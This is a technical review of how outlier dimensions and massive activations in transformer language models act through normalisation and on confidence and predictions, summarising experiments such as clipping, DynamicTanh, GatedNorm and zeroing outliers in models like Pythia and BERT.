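A persistent outlier dimension can control the scale of all the other dimensions, because one large value shrinks the rest during normalisation. Qiu and colleagues call this outlier-driven rescaling and argue that models need it to train stably. They apply the same idea to attention sinks, which take up softmax weight and so shrink what other tokens contribute. There is good evidence that outliers rescale other dimensions, but the evidence that models need this rescaling is weaker, because some models without this mechanism predict text equally well.

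### One large value and one small gain

Take a hidden state with 2,048 dimensions, the width of the models Qiu and colleagues trained. Suppose every ordinary dimension has the value 1 and a single outlier dimension has the value $v$. The root mean square is then

$$\text{RMS}=\sqrt{\frac{2{,}047+v^2}{2{,}048}}$$

and RMSNorm divides every dimension by it.

| Outlier value $v$ | Ordinary dimensions after division | Outlier after division | Outlier after a gain of 0.006 |
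|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.006 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 18.3 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.67 | 33.6 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.41 | 41.2 | 0.25 |

An outlier of 50, too small to count as a massive activation, shrinks every other dimension by a third. Division alone would only shift length from the ordinary dimensions to the outlier, which would make up 55% of the normalised vector's squared length. The learned gains prevent this by scaling the outlier down. Qiu and colleagues found gains as low as 0.006 for outlier dimensions, while most gains are close to 1. With a gain of 0.006, the outlier's share drops to about 0.004%, so the block receives smaller values in the ordinary dimensions and almost nothing from the outlier.

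The paper proves a general version. Let $r$ be the outlier's size as a fraction of the whole vector's length, $g_{\max}$ the largest gain, and $\epsilon g_{\max}$ an upper limit on the outlier's own gain. The normalised vector $\bar h$ then satisfies

$$\text{RMS}(\bar h)\le g_{\max}\sqrt{(1-r^2)+\epsilon^2r^2}$$

The larger the outlier's share of the hidden state, the lower the upper bound on the size of what the block reads. This requires the small gain, because with $\epsilon=1$ the square root is always 1 and the outlier has no effect on the bound. The result shows that a model can use an outlier to reduce the size of what the block reads, but not that it does.

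The trained gains suggest that models do use it, at least in part. In one baseline model, dimension 304 was persistently large, and its gain fell as low as 0.004 in the normalisation before a feed-forward block. The most extreme gain the paper marks before an attention block is 0.32, which would leave the outlier in the example with about 11% of the squared length. The outlier may therefore still affect attention directly.

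An outlier can be useful even if it has the same value at every token. RMSNorm normally erases differences in overall size between tokens. Suppose the ordinary dimensions are all 1 at one token and all 2 at another. Without an outlier, they all become 1, but with an outlier of 50 at both tokens, they become 0.67 and 0.88. The block therefore still receives a difference in signal strength, which fixed gains could not preserve.

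### Clipping during training

If models depend on this mechanism, limiting the outliers should harm them. Qiu and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter models on 120 billion tokens while capping residual-stream activations at a threshold. They did this with standard attention and with gated attention, which reduces attention sinks and massive activations.

| Attention | Clipping threshold | Largest activation | Final loss |
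|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Standard | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Standard | 100 | – | Training diverged |
| Standard | 10 | – | Training diverged |
| Gated | None | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.958 |
| Gated | 10 | 10 | 1.960 |

Clipping the standard model affects massive activations and, at low thresholds, persistent outlier dimensions too. The gated runs come closer to testing the persistent dimensions alone, although some massive activations probably remained, given the peak of 2,800. With gated attention, the model could train even at a threshold of 10, so Qiu and colleagues conclude that the instability comes mainly from disrupting the rescaling in attention. They attribute the remaining degradation of 0.003 to the persistent dimensions.

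That increase in loss, 0.003, is very small. It raises perplexity by about 0.3%, and the paper gives only one result per setting. When Abouzeid (2026), in *Does Your Optimizer Care How You Normalize?*, trained the same 1-billion-parameter model with three seeds, the losses had a standard deviation of 0.008. Those runs were much shorter and probably noisier, but a difference of 0.003 between single runs is still weak evidence that persistent outlier dimensions matter.

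The divergence at 100 is a much larger effect, but it has more than one possible explanation. Small activations alone do not prevent training, since activations in one of the sandwich-normalised 7-billion-parameter models described earlier never exceeded 92 and that model trained normally. A standard clipping function also passes no gradient back through values above the threshold, which could disturb training regardless of what the outliers do.

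All these models learned their weights with the threshold in place, so they could adapt to it. The loss of 0.003 at a threshold of 10 is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if someone applied the same threshold to a model trained without one, because that model's weights are already fixed.

Qiu and colleagues also limited outliers indirectly, by replacing the SiLU function in the feed-forward blocks with a sigmoid. A sigmoid never exceeds 1, which rules out the quadratic growth described earlier. The largest activation fell from 6,000 to 1,300, and the loss rose by 0.011. With gated attention, the sigmoid version had a slightly lower loss than the SiLU version (1.955 against 1.957). This fits the idea that SiLU helps partly by producing outliers, which are less useful once the model has gates.

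### Removing normalisation

Without a shared divisor, an outlier can't rescale anything. DynamicTanh, the bounded function from the 7-billion-parameter runs described earlier, has no such divisor. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) introduced it in this form:

$$\text{DyT}(x)=\gamma\odot\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta$$

Here $\alpha$ is one learned number per layer, while $\gamma$ and $\beta$ have a learned value for each dimension. The tanh function is nearly linear around zero and flattens towards −1 and 1.

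In Qiu and colleagues' 2-billion-parameter model, DynamicTanh cut the largest activation to 73 but raised the final loss from the standard model's 1.964 to 2.216. That increase of 0.252 means about 29% higher perplexity. The paper reports an increase of 0.259, which is the gap to the gated-attention model.

Adding gates recovered most of the loss. DynamicTanh with gated attention finished 0.084 above the equivalent RMSNorm model, and adding another gate after each DynamicTanh layer reduced the gap to 0.018. Qiu and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had lacked a way to rescale.

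However, the difference in learning rates seriously confounds this comparison. Without gated attention, DynamicTanh trained only at a peak learning rate of 0.0005, while the RMSNorm model used 0.0043. With gated attention, the best rate for DynamicTanh rose to 0.002. The paper gives no result for RMSNorm at 0.0005, so slower learning may explain some of DynamicTanh's worse performance. In the runs by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, dividing the learning rate by four raised the loss by the equivalent of about 0.16, even with normalisation intact.

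### Giving the model another way to rescale

A more constructive test is to provide the rescaling explicitly and see whether the outliers disappear. Qiu and colleagues tried this with two additions to models that already had gated attention.

PreAffine multiplies the hidden state by a learned vector $\lambda_1$ before normalisation:

$$\text{PreAffine}(x)=\text{RMSNorm}(\lambda_1\odot x)$$

The model can then keep a moderate value in the residual stream and enlarge it just before the division. In one model, $\lambda_1$ reached 7.19 in dimension 1326, while the normal gain for that dimension, applied after the division, was only 0.06. The outlier still rescales the other dimensions, but it exists only inside the normalisation step.

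GatedNorm adds a gate after normalisation. For a normalised vector $y$, it computes

$$y'=\sigma\big(W_{\text{up}}\,\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{down}}\,y)\big)\odot y$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. $W_{\text{down}}$ reduces the vector to a few numbers, such as 16, and $W_{\text{up}}$ expands these into one gate value between 0 and 1 for each dimension. The block can therefore turn dimensions down individually, according to the token's content. The gates add 3.7 million parameters, about 0.2% of the 2-billion-parameter model (the paper says 2%), and slow it by about 5%.

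| 2-billion-parameter model with gated attention | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| No addition | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 |
| GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

Heat maps of a 24.6-billion-parameter model show which kind of outlier shrank, which the largest activation alone does not. Without PreAffine or GatedNorm, dimension 304 was large at token after token, forming a stripe in the heat map. PreAffine removed the stripe, and GatedNorm greatly weakened it. With GatedNorm, the gain furthest from 1 in the normalisation before attention was 0.73, so the normalisation no longer scaled any dimension down strongly.

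Persistent outlier dimensions also appeared in a model with only linear attention, which has no softmax and no massive activations, so these dimensions evidently do not depend on attention sinks. Adding GatedNorm to this model cut the largest activation from 510 to 110 and lowered the loss by 0.004.

The most informative variant multiplies the whole vector by a single number. It reduced persistent outlier dimensions about as much as GatedNorm did, but its loss was close to that of the model without a gate. Outliers provide the same kind of overall scaling, so this gate was enough to make them largely unnecessary. GatedNorm's improvement therefore probably comes from controlling each dimension separately rather than from having fewer outliers.

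Smaller outliers should also make a model easier to compress. Qiu and colleagues trained 24-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens, then converted the models' weights and activations to 4-bit numbers. The table gives average scores on 11 benchmarks. SmoothQuant, a standard method, moves some of the scale from activations into weights before rounding.

| Model with gated attention | 16-bit | 4-bit | 4-bit with SmoothQuant |
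|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | 52.71 | 50.89 | 51.23 |
| PreAffine | 52.99 | 49.84 | 50.23 |
| GatedNorm | 54.79 | 53.43 | 53.56 |

GatedNorm lost the least from compression. Without SmoothQuant, it lost 2.9 points on MGSM, a set of maths problems in many languages, while the model with no addition lost 7.4. PreAffine made compression more damaging even though it reduced the outliers in the residual stream, so reducing those outliers is not enough to make a model easy to compress. According to Qiu and colleagues, PreAffine only moves outliers elsewhere, while GatedNorm tends to give the largest normalised values smaller gates.

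GatedNorm's average gain of 2.1 points at 16 bits is unevenly spread across benchmarks. One mathematics benchmark, where the score rose from 53.92 to 62.70, accounts for 0.8 points of it.

### Why did DynamicTanh cost nothing in a 7-billion-parameter model?

Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that their DynamicTanh model matched its RMSNorm baseline, and they conclude that the outliers are a by-product of the architecture. Qiu and colleagues conclude from their own DynamicTanh result that the rescaling is essential. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (Byun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) is a useful third comparison because they tuned the learning rate separately for each method.

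A positive difference in the table means DynamicTanh did worse than RMSNorm. The studies used different texts, so only the differences are comparable, and only roughly.

| Study | Parameters | Training tokens | Learning rate with DynamicTanh | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Transformers without Normalization* | 7 billion | 200 billion | 0.0003 | +0.01 |
| Sun, Canziani and colleagues | 7 billion | 100 billion | 0.0003 | −0.01 |
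| Byun and colleagues | 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.0001 | +0.017 |
| Byun and colleagues | 374 million | 7.5 billion | 0.0001 | +0.083 |
| Qiu and colleagues | 2 billion | 120 billion | 0.0005 | +0.252 |
| Abouzeid | 1 billion | 1 billion | 0.0003 | +0.32 |

The learning rate probably explains much of this. Qiu and colleagues compared DynamicTanh with a baseline whose learning rate was about 14 times that of the 7-billion-parameter runs, too high for DynamicTanh to train. Byun and colleagues found that DynamicTanh's best rate was the lowest of the five they tried, a third of the best rate for RMSNorm. With each method at its own best rate, DynamicTanh did only 0.017 worse than RMSNorm in the 1-billion-parameter model.

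The rate can't fully explain the gap, because Abouzeid used the same rate as the 7-billion-parameter runs and found the largest gap in the table. Abouzeid's runs lasted only 1,000 steps, so DynamicTanh may have had too little time to catch up. The gap also depended on the optimiser, falling to 0.22 when Abouzeid used Muon instead of AdamW.

DynamicTanh is also sensitive to its starting values. *Transformers without Normalization* reports that language models, unlike image models, needed a carefully chosen initial $\alpha$, with smaller values for wider models. They also needed an extra learned multiplier after the token embeddings, because without it the initial activations were too small and training made little progress. With these adjustments, DynamicTanh matched RMSNorm at 34 and 70 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues do not report their initial $\alpha$ or mention the multiplier.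 Two of the researchers behind the 7-billion-parameter run, Jiachen Zhu and Yann LeCun, had helped develop DynamicTanh and would have known about both adjustments.

Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) also found in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* that the results depend on the set-up. In a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, DynamicTanh removed massive activations but lowered benchmark scores. Combining it with a method that rescales the weights during training preserved the scores.

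The gap may also depend on model size. It was smaller in the larger of Byun and colleagues' two models and close to zero in models with 7 billion parameters or more. But the larger models also trained on more text, and Byun and colleagues chose their settings on the 1-billion-parameter model, which may have disadvantaged their smaller one.

The amount of data is a less convincing explanation for Qiu and colleagues' result. In *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, Verma (2026) trained a 64-million-parameter model on different amounts of text. DynamicTanh lowered the validation loss by 27.3% with 1 million tokens, apparently by limiting memorisation, but raised it by 18.8% with 118 million. All of Verma's models had fewer than two training tokens per parameter, whereas Qiu and colleagues' had 60.

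Verma also found that two of six small Llama-style models with DynamicTanh failed to learn. In a follow-up test, all three seeds trained successfully once Verma replaced the SwiGLU blocks. SwiGLU may push activations into the flat part of the tanh function, where different large inputs give almost the same output. But SwiGLU alone does not make DynamicTanh fail, because the successful 7-billion-parameter models also used it.

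These results favour a narrower version of the hypothesis, in which rescaling mainly lets a model train at high learning rates. With gated attention, DynamicTanh trained stably at the baseline's learning rate of 0.0043, which it could not do alone. In the conference talk *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models*, Qiu also emphasises stable optimisation. Qiu and colleagues leave open why rescaling helps training. Training RMSNorm and DynamicTanh models at the same series of learning rates, with properly tuned starting values, would show how much of the 0.252 comes from losing the rescaling.

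## How do large dimensions affect the model's predictions and confidence?

Large values near the end of a model can affect its predictions in two ways. They can enlarge the hidden state before the final normalisation, which shrinks all the logits and makes the model less confident without changing its preferred word. They can also pass through the unembedding matrix and raise the logits of particular words. The best evidence for the shrinking effect comes from individual neurons, which are not outlier dimensions. Last-layer outlier dimensions mostly raise the logits of common words, and zeroing these dimensions makes most models less accurate.

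### Shrinking all the logits together

Suppose a model gives three candidate words logits of 4, 2 and 0. Halving the logits keeps the words in the same order but spreads the probability more evenly among them. Entropy, used earlier for singular values, also measures this spread. Higher entropy means a less confident prediction.

| Logits | Probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.44 |
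| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.83 |

A model can shrink its logits by adding a vector $w$ that the unembedding matrix $W_U$ nearly ignores, so that $W_U w\approx 0$. The vector contributes almost nothing to the logits itself, but it makes the final normalisation divide by a larger number. With the learned gains folded into $W_U$, the logits for a hidden state $h$ become

$$W_U\,\frac{h+w}{\text{RMS}(h+w)}\approx\frac{\text{RMS}(h)}{\text{RMS}(h+w)}\cdot W_U\,\frac{h}{\text{RMS}(h)}$$

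The fraction at the front is the same for every word. If $w$ is perpendicular to $h$, it must be about 1.7 times as long as $h$ to halve the logits.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) showed that certain neurons in the last feed-forward block work this way. A neuron is one of the block's intermediate values, and it adds a fixed output vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. The paper's "entropy neurons" have unusually long output vectors that barely favour any word over another. Weight decay penalises long vectors, so the length of these vectors suggests they are useful.

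The neurons' output vectors lie almost entirely in what the paper calls an effective null space. GPT-2 Small, a model with 768 dimensions, has about a dozen directions that its unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. For a neuron with output vector $w_i$, the share of its length in that space is

$$\rho_i=\frac{\lVert V_0^{\top}w_i\rVert}{\lVert w_i\rVert}$$

where the columns of $V_0$ are the directions with the smallest singular values. Neurons with the highest $\rho$ also acted most strongly through normalisation.

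Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss, then repeated the test with the normalisation divisor held at its original value. For randomly chosen neurons, the two results were about the same. For entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2-7B and Microsoft's Phi-2, holding the divisor fixed removed about 80% of the effect on loss. In Pythia and Gemma 2B it removed only 30–40%, so entropy neurons in those models also act on the logits directly.

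Training with dropout may encourage this arrangement. A Pythia model with 160 million parameters had a more pronounced null space when trained with dropout than an otherwise identical model trained without it.

### When entropy neurons lower confidence

In GPT-2 Small, one entropy neuron reduces the loss when the model is confidently wrong. Stolfo and colleagues capped the neuron's activation at its average. Correct predictions improved slightly, but the loss on confidently wrong predictions increased sharply. In one example, the model wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's strong activation limited the loss. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2-7B had a similar effect.

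The neuron is especially active in repeated text, where a model can often predict the next token by copying what came before. When Stolfo and colleagues presented 100 tokens twice in a row, clipping the neuron during the second copy reduced entropy by up to 70%. The reduction was up to 20% with naturally repeated phrases. Attention heads that detect repetition help activate the neuron. When the researchers forced the most important of these heads to attend only to the first token, the neuron's average activation fell from about 9 to 4. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) follows up on this link and examines whether entropy neurons help regulate copying from the context.

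*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that most entropy neurons in a base model are still entropy neurons after the training that turns it into an assistant. For these neurons, a ratio based on output-vector length and effect on the logits generally differed between the two models by less than 1% of its average. This comparison covers only the weights, so the neurons could still be active in different situations.

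### How far the comparison with outlier dimensions holds

A persistent outlier dimension is a single coordinate of the residual stream, whereas an entropy neuron writes along a direction that can spread over many coordinates, none of which has to be extreme. Both can increase the normalization divisor while contributing little to what the next step uses.

If a persistent outlier dimension reached the final normalisation and had a tiny gain there, zeroing it beforehand would scale up all the logits. In the earlier example, an outlier of 50 among 2,048 dimensions shrank the others to 0.67 of their size. Removing it would turn logits of 4, 2 and 0 into about 6, 3 and 0, and raise the top probability from 0.87 to 0.95. This is only a calculation, and Stolfo and colleagues intervened on neurons, so their results don't show that clipping a persistent outlier dimension would have this effect in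 a real model.

Massive activations fit this mechanism less well. Normalisation treats each token separately, so a huge value at the first token cannot directly shrink the logits at a later one, though it can affect later predictions through attention. Stolfo and colleagues also cite work by Nicola Cancedda that connects attention sinks with the directions that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero, which suggests that the two mechanisms may use some of the same directions.

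For last-layer outlier dimensions the comparison mostly fails, because in most models they have a large direct effect on the logits.

### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

If entropy neurons work through normalisation, they should have no effect in a model without it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested this by replacing the changing divisor in each normalisation step with a fixed average in all four GPT-2 models (124 million to 1.5 billion parameters). They replaced one divisor at a time, fine-tuned the model between replacements, and added a training penalty to discourage hidden states from varying in size between tokens.

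The resulting models still worked, though their loss on filtered text from the Pile, a large public text collection, was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best comparison model. In GPT-2 Medium, the same three neurons still had the long output vectors typical of entropy neurons, but replacing their activations with averages no longer changed the predictions. In the original model, the same replacement lowered entropy by more than 3% while changing the loss by only 0.1%. This is strong evidence that the neurons' effect depends on a changing divisor.

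The effect on overall confidence is less clear. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Model | Entropy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, original | 2.86 | 0.019 |
| GPT-2 Medium, LayerNorm removed | 2.53 | 0.034 |
| GPT-2 XL, original | 2.40 | 0.022 |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuned with LayerNorm | 2.36 | 0.022 |
| GPT-2 XL, LayerNorm removed | 2.38 | 0.025 |

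The paper prints the first calibration error as 0.0019, but its confidence interval runs from 0.018 to 0.020.

Removing LayerNorm made GPT-2 Medium clearly overconfident and lowered its entropy by about 12% overall, but its three main entropy neurons can explain only part of that change. In GPT-2 XL, removing LayerNorm lowered entropy less than ordinary fine-tuning did and raised calibration error much less than in GPT-2 Medium, so the GPT-2 Medium result may not apply to larger models. Baroni and colleagues also disabled three entropy neurons in a fine-tuned GPT-2 Small that still had LayerNorm. Its entropy then matched that of the version without LayerNorm, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06.

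Removing LayerNorm also caused a rare but extreme failure. In GPT-2 XL, three of the 10,000 sequences of unfiltered text raised the average loss to 130, with losses on single tokens reaching the millions. These extreme losses began at characters, such as tabs and page breaks, that were missing from the fine-tuning data. Normalisation limits the length of the vector that the unembedding matrix multiplies, and therefore the size of the logits, but the fixed divisor that replaced it does not.

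The experiment also affected the first token, whose hidden state normally grows to a length of about 3,600 in GPT-2 Medium. Without LayerNorm, the length stayed between about 300 and 500. The share of heads with an attention sink fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%. The penalty on size differences probably contributed to the shorter hidden states, although Baroni and colleagues saw the same change in runs without the penalty.

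### Neurons that follow word frequency

A model can also become more or less confident by moving its predictions towards the general frequency of words. Stolfo and colleagues found "token-frequency neurons" in GPT-2 Small and two Pythia models that change each token's logit roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. If the change is $c\log f_t$ for a token with frequency $f_t$, the new probability is

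$$p'_t\propto p_t\,f_t^{\,c}$$

With $c=0.1$, a word that is 10,000 times as common as another gains a factor of about 2.5 over it.

When Pythia-410M is uncertain, its predictions tend to resemble the overall frequency distribution of tokens. One token-frequency neuron moves them closer to that distribution by suppressing common words. According to Stolfo and colleagues, this works because the model already predicts common words more often than their frequency warrants.

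### Outlier dimensions that favour common words

Macocco and colleagues found a similar preference in last-layer outlier dimensions. They zeroed these dimensions in their eight models and had the models predict the next token for the same 50,000 Wikipedia passages. They measured the activations after the final normalisation, where the unembedding matrix multiplies them, so zeroing them did not change the normalisation's divisor and any effect came directly through the logits.

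| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, outliers zeroed | Distinct tokens predicted, full model | Distinct tokens predicted, outliers zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
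| Qwen2.5-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| StableLM 2 12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

In most models, zeroing the outlier dimensions lowered accuracy and widened the range of words predicted. Zeroing the same number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%.

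The reverse test kept only the outlier dimensions and zeroed all the others. Pythia-12B then predicted just 195 different tokens, including "the" 15,272 times and "a" 5,015 times. Its accuracy was 4.7%, compared with less than 0.1% when 36 random dimensions were kept instead. Always favouring common words is a crude strategy that can still get some predictions right, because "the" and "a" alone were the correct answer in 7.5% of the passages.

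Macocco and colleagues also plotted how often a model predicted each token against how common the token is, with both on logarithmic scales. A slope of 1 means predictions rise in proportion to frequency. The slope for Pythia-12B was 1.35, so the model over-predicted common tokens, as Stolfo and colleagues found in a smaller Pythia model. Zeroing the outlier dimensions lowered the slope to 0.74, so the model then under-predicted common tokens. The two groups may be describing parts of one mechanism, but neither tested whether token-frequency neurons write to the outlier dimensions.

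Three models do not fit the pattern. In OPT-13B and Gemma 2 9B, the outlier dimensions' effects on the logits of the words they favour add up to almost zero, so zeroing these dimensions has little effect. StableLM 2 12B depends heavily on its outlier dimensions, but zeroing them narrowed its vocabulary and raised the slope from 1.27 to 1.72. These dimensions evidently do something else, which the study does not identify.

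### How a rare word can still win

Last-layer outlier dimensions stay extreme even for many inputs where the next word should be rare. To see how a rare word can win, Macocco and colleagues split each logit into a part from the set of outlier dimensions $O$ and a part from all the others:

$$\text{logit}_t=\sum_{i\in O}c_i\,u_{ti}+\sum_{i\notin O}c_i\,u_{ti}$$

Here $c_i$ is the activation in dimension $i$ and $u_{ti}$ is the matching entry in the unembedding row for token $t$.

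In Pythia-12B, the outlier dimensions act like a constant bias toward "the", adding about 5 to its logit whether or not it is the right word. This multiplies the word's odds by about 150. When the model correctly predicts "States", the outlier dimensions still raise the logit of "the", but the other 5,084 dimensions raise the logit of "States" by more.

The numbers in the next table are invented, and each text has only two candidate words. The outlier dimensions always add 5 to the score for "the" and 1 to the score for any other word. In the first text, the other dimensions add 12 to "States" and 4 to "the". In the second, they add 5 to "the" and 6 to "its".

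| Correct word | Rival | Lead with outliers | Lead without outliers | Probability of the correct word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | the | 13 − 9 = 4 | 12 − 4 = 8 | 98% → 99.97% |
| the | its | 10 − 7 = 3 | 5 − 6 = −1 | 95% → 27% |

Without the outlier dimensions, the rare word leads by a larger margin and the common word is no longer the top prediction. Zeroing these dimensions can therefore lower accuracy while widening the range of predicted words. It can also raise the model's confidence on one text and lower it on another.

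If the preference really is constant, replacing each outlier dimension with its average should preserve most of it. Macocco and colleagues tested only zeroing.

Fixed weights seem to produce the large values. In Pythia-12B, 20 of the 39 extreme entries in the final LayerNorm's bias were in outlier dimensions, as were 25 of the 43 extreme entries in the second-strongest output direction of the last feed-forward block. This overlap is far greater than chance would produce, but the evidence is correlational because the researchers did not change these weights.

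### The preference during training

Pythia-12B learned to favour common words before it developed outlier dimensions that do this. At step 500, it already over-predicted "the", "and" and "of", although its only outlier dimension had no effect on accuracy.

| Training step | Outlier dimensions | Also outliers at the end | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, outliers zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0 | 11.4% | 11.4% |
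| 4,000 | 38 | 11 | 31.1% | 30.7% |
| 16,000 | 22 | 9 | 37.6% | 34.3% |
| 64,000 | 21 | 18 | 41.1% | 35.7% |
| 143,000 | 36 | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% |

The model had many outlier dimensions by step 4,000, but zeroing them then lowered accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points at the end of training. Between steps 16,000 and 143,000, the full model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, while its accuracy with the outliers zeroed showed no net change. Macocco and colleagues suggest that when a few dimensions handle the preference for common words, the rest can specialise in context. The figures are consistent with that idea. They also show that the number of outlier dimensions is a poor measure of how much a model depends on them.

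### The opposite result in BERT

BERT, a 2018 Google model, fills in missing words using the text on both sides. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) found in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* that disabling two of BERT's outlier dimensions made it predict common words more often and rare words less often. Macocco and colleagues saw the opposite in most of their models.

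The two experiments removed different things. Puccetti and colleagues chose dimensions whose LayerNorm weights and biases were unusually large across the layers, and zeroed those parameters in all 12. These dimensions are closer to persistent outlier dimensions than to last-layer ones. Removing them also disrupted attention. In the paper's example, the heads of the tenth layer no longer concentrated on punctuation and the special markers around each sentence. A model that has lost much of its information about context may fall back on common words.

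BERT's output stage probably adds to this effect. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, found that a bias in the final LayerNorm of BERT and GPT-2 raises the probability of common words. Removing it made predictions more even, which agrees with Macocco and colleagues' results. Puccetti and colleagues left that LayerNorm in place, so it still raised the probability of common words while the evidence from context became weaker. This explanation reconciles the three results, but none of the studies tested it directly.

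Puccetti and colleagues also linked BERT's outliers to the skewed frequency of words in its training data. They trained small versions of BERT from scratch, including one on text in which they had replaced many common tokens with random rare ones. Disabling the outlier dimension whose loss did the most harm lowered that model's accuracy on a reasoning test by 2.4 points, compared with 12.7 points for a model trained on normal text. The model trained on altered text also performed worse overall, which may explain some of the difference.

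### What happens to confidence

Macocco and colleagues also measured surprisal, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the correct next token. Lower values are better. The table gives its lower quartile, median and upper quartile over all passages.

| Model | Full model | Outliers zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 0.6, 1.9, 4.0 | 1.0, 2.8, 4.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5, 1.6, 3.5 | 0.6, 1.9, 4.0 |
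| Llama 3 8B | 0.4, 1.5, 3.4 | 0.6, 2.1, 4.2 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.2, 1.2, 3.2 | 0.6, 2.2, 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.3, 1.4, 3.4 | 0.7, 3.2, 7.0 |
| OPT-13B | 0.6, 1.9, 4.1 | 0.6, 2.0, 4.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0, 1.4, 14.9 | 0.0, 1.5, 14.9 |
| StableLM 2 12B | 0.4, 1.5, 3.4 | 0.8, 3.3, 8.4 |

In Qwen2.5-14B, the median probability of the correct token fell from about 25% to 4%. At the upper quartile of surprisal, it fell from about 3% to 0.1%. The damage therefore extends well beyond cases where two words were almost equally likely. Gemma's upper-quartile surprisal of 14.9 is strangely high, because guessing at random from its vocabulary would give about 12.4. Something in the set-up may not have suited Gemma, which makes its unchanged surprisal harder to interpret.

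Higher surprisal does not show whether a model is overconfident. Suppose two models each give the correct word a probability of 4%, but the first gives its top choice, a wrong word, 10% and the second gives its wrong top choice 90%. Both have the same surprisal, but only the second is badly overconfident. Measuring calibration requires the probability of each model's top choice, which Macocco and colleagues do not report. Their results show that last-layer outlier dimensions affect probabilities as well as accuracy in most of the models, but not whether zeroing those dimensions makes confidence more or less reliable.

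Weakening a model's preference for common words can harm its predictions much less than removing it. Kobayashi and colleagues weakened this preference in GPT-2 by scaling down the final LayerNorm bias, which is a whole vector rather than a set of outlier dimensions. In GPT-2 XL, reducing the bias to 70% of its normal strength raised perplexity only from 11.4 to 11.5 and made generated text slightly more varied. Removing it raised perplexity to 12.1. Perplexity rose far more in GPT-2 Small, from 19.4 to 24.1 at 60% strength and to 65.9 without the bias.

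## What breaks when outlier dimensions are zeroed or clipped in a trained model?

Zeroing as few as two massive activations can reduce a trained model's accuracy to chance, while replacing them with their average values changes almost nothing. Zeroing does little harm to some models, but researchers have found no reliable way to predict which ones. There is much less evidence on clipping the residual stream of a trained language model, although simple arithmetic shows how it could do harm. Most of the experiments in this section concern massive activations, but the first few concern persistent outlier dimensions. None concern last-layer outlier dimensions, whose removal made most models less accurate.

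### Four ways to change an activation

Papers often describe zeroing, clipping, mean replacement and selective masking alike as "suppressing" outliers, but these operations leave very different values behind. For an activation $h_i$ and a threshold $\tau$, clipping computes

$$h_i\leftarrow\text{sign}(h_i)\,\min(|h_i|,\tau)$$

The table applies each operation to a massive activation of 2,700 whose average over many texts is 2,557.

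| Operation | New value | What the model keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | 0 | Nothing |
| Clipping at 100 | 100 | The sign, with a much smaller size |
| Mean replacement | 2,557 | The usual value, without the variation between texts |
| Selective masking | 0 or 2,700 | Depends on whether the rule selects this dimension |

Selective masking zeroes the dimensions that a rule selects, such as those with the largest learned gains, so it can leave the largest activations unchanged.

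The scope of a change also matters. Zeroing one activation at the first token is a far smaller change than zeroing that dimension at every token, and a change in one layer may have different effects from the same change in every layer.

### Early tests on persistent outliers

The first removal experiments used older models. In 2021, Olga Kovaleva and colleagues disabled a few outlier weights in BERT that cause spikes at particular dimensions of its output vectors. According to *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), this made both the training loss and accuracy on downstream tasks much worse.

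A year later, Dettmers and colleagues zeroed persistent outlier dimensions. Perplexity rose by 600–1,000%, compared with about 0.1% when they zeroed the same number of random dimensions. Zeroing a whole dimension removes both its typical value and any information it carries about the text, so this test could not show which loss raised perplexity.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Suppression*, clipped activations in RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, just after the nonlinear function in the feed-forward blocks. They tested the model on deciding whether a sentence answers a question. Clipping all values between 10 and 100 to 10 left accuracy at 91.02%, but clipping further made it drop suddenly to 85.93%. The values above 10 came from only about 3% of tokens, and Wei and colleagues concluded that these values were unimportant.

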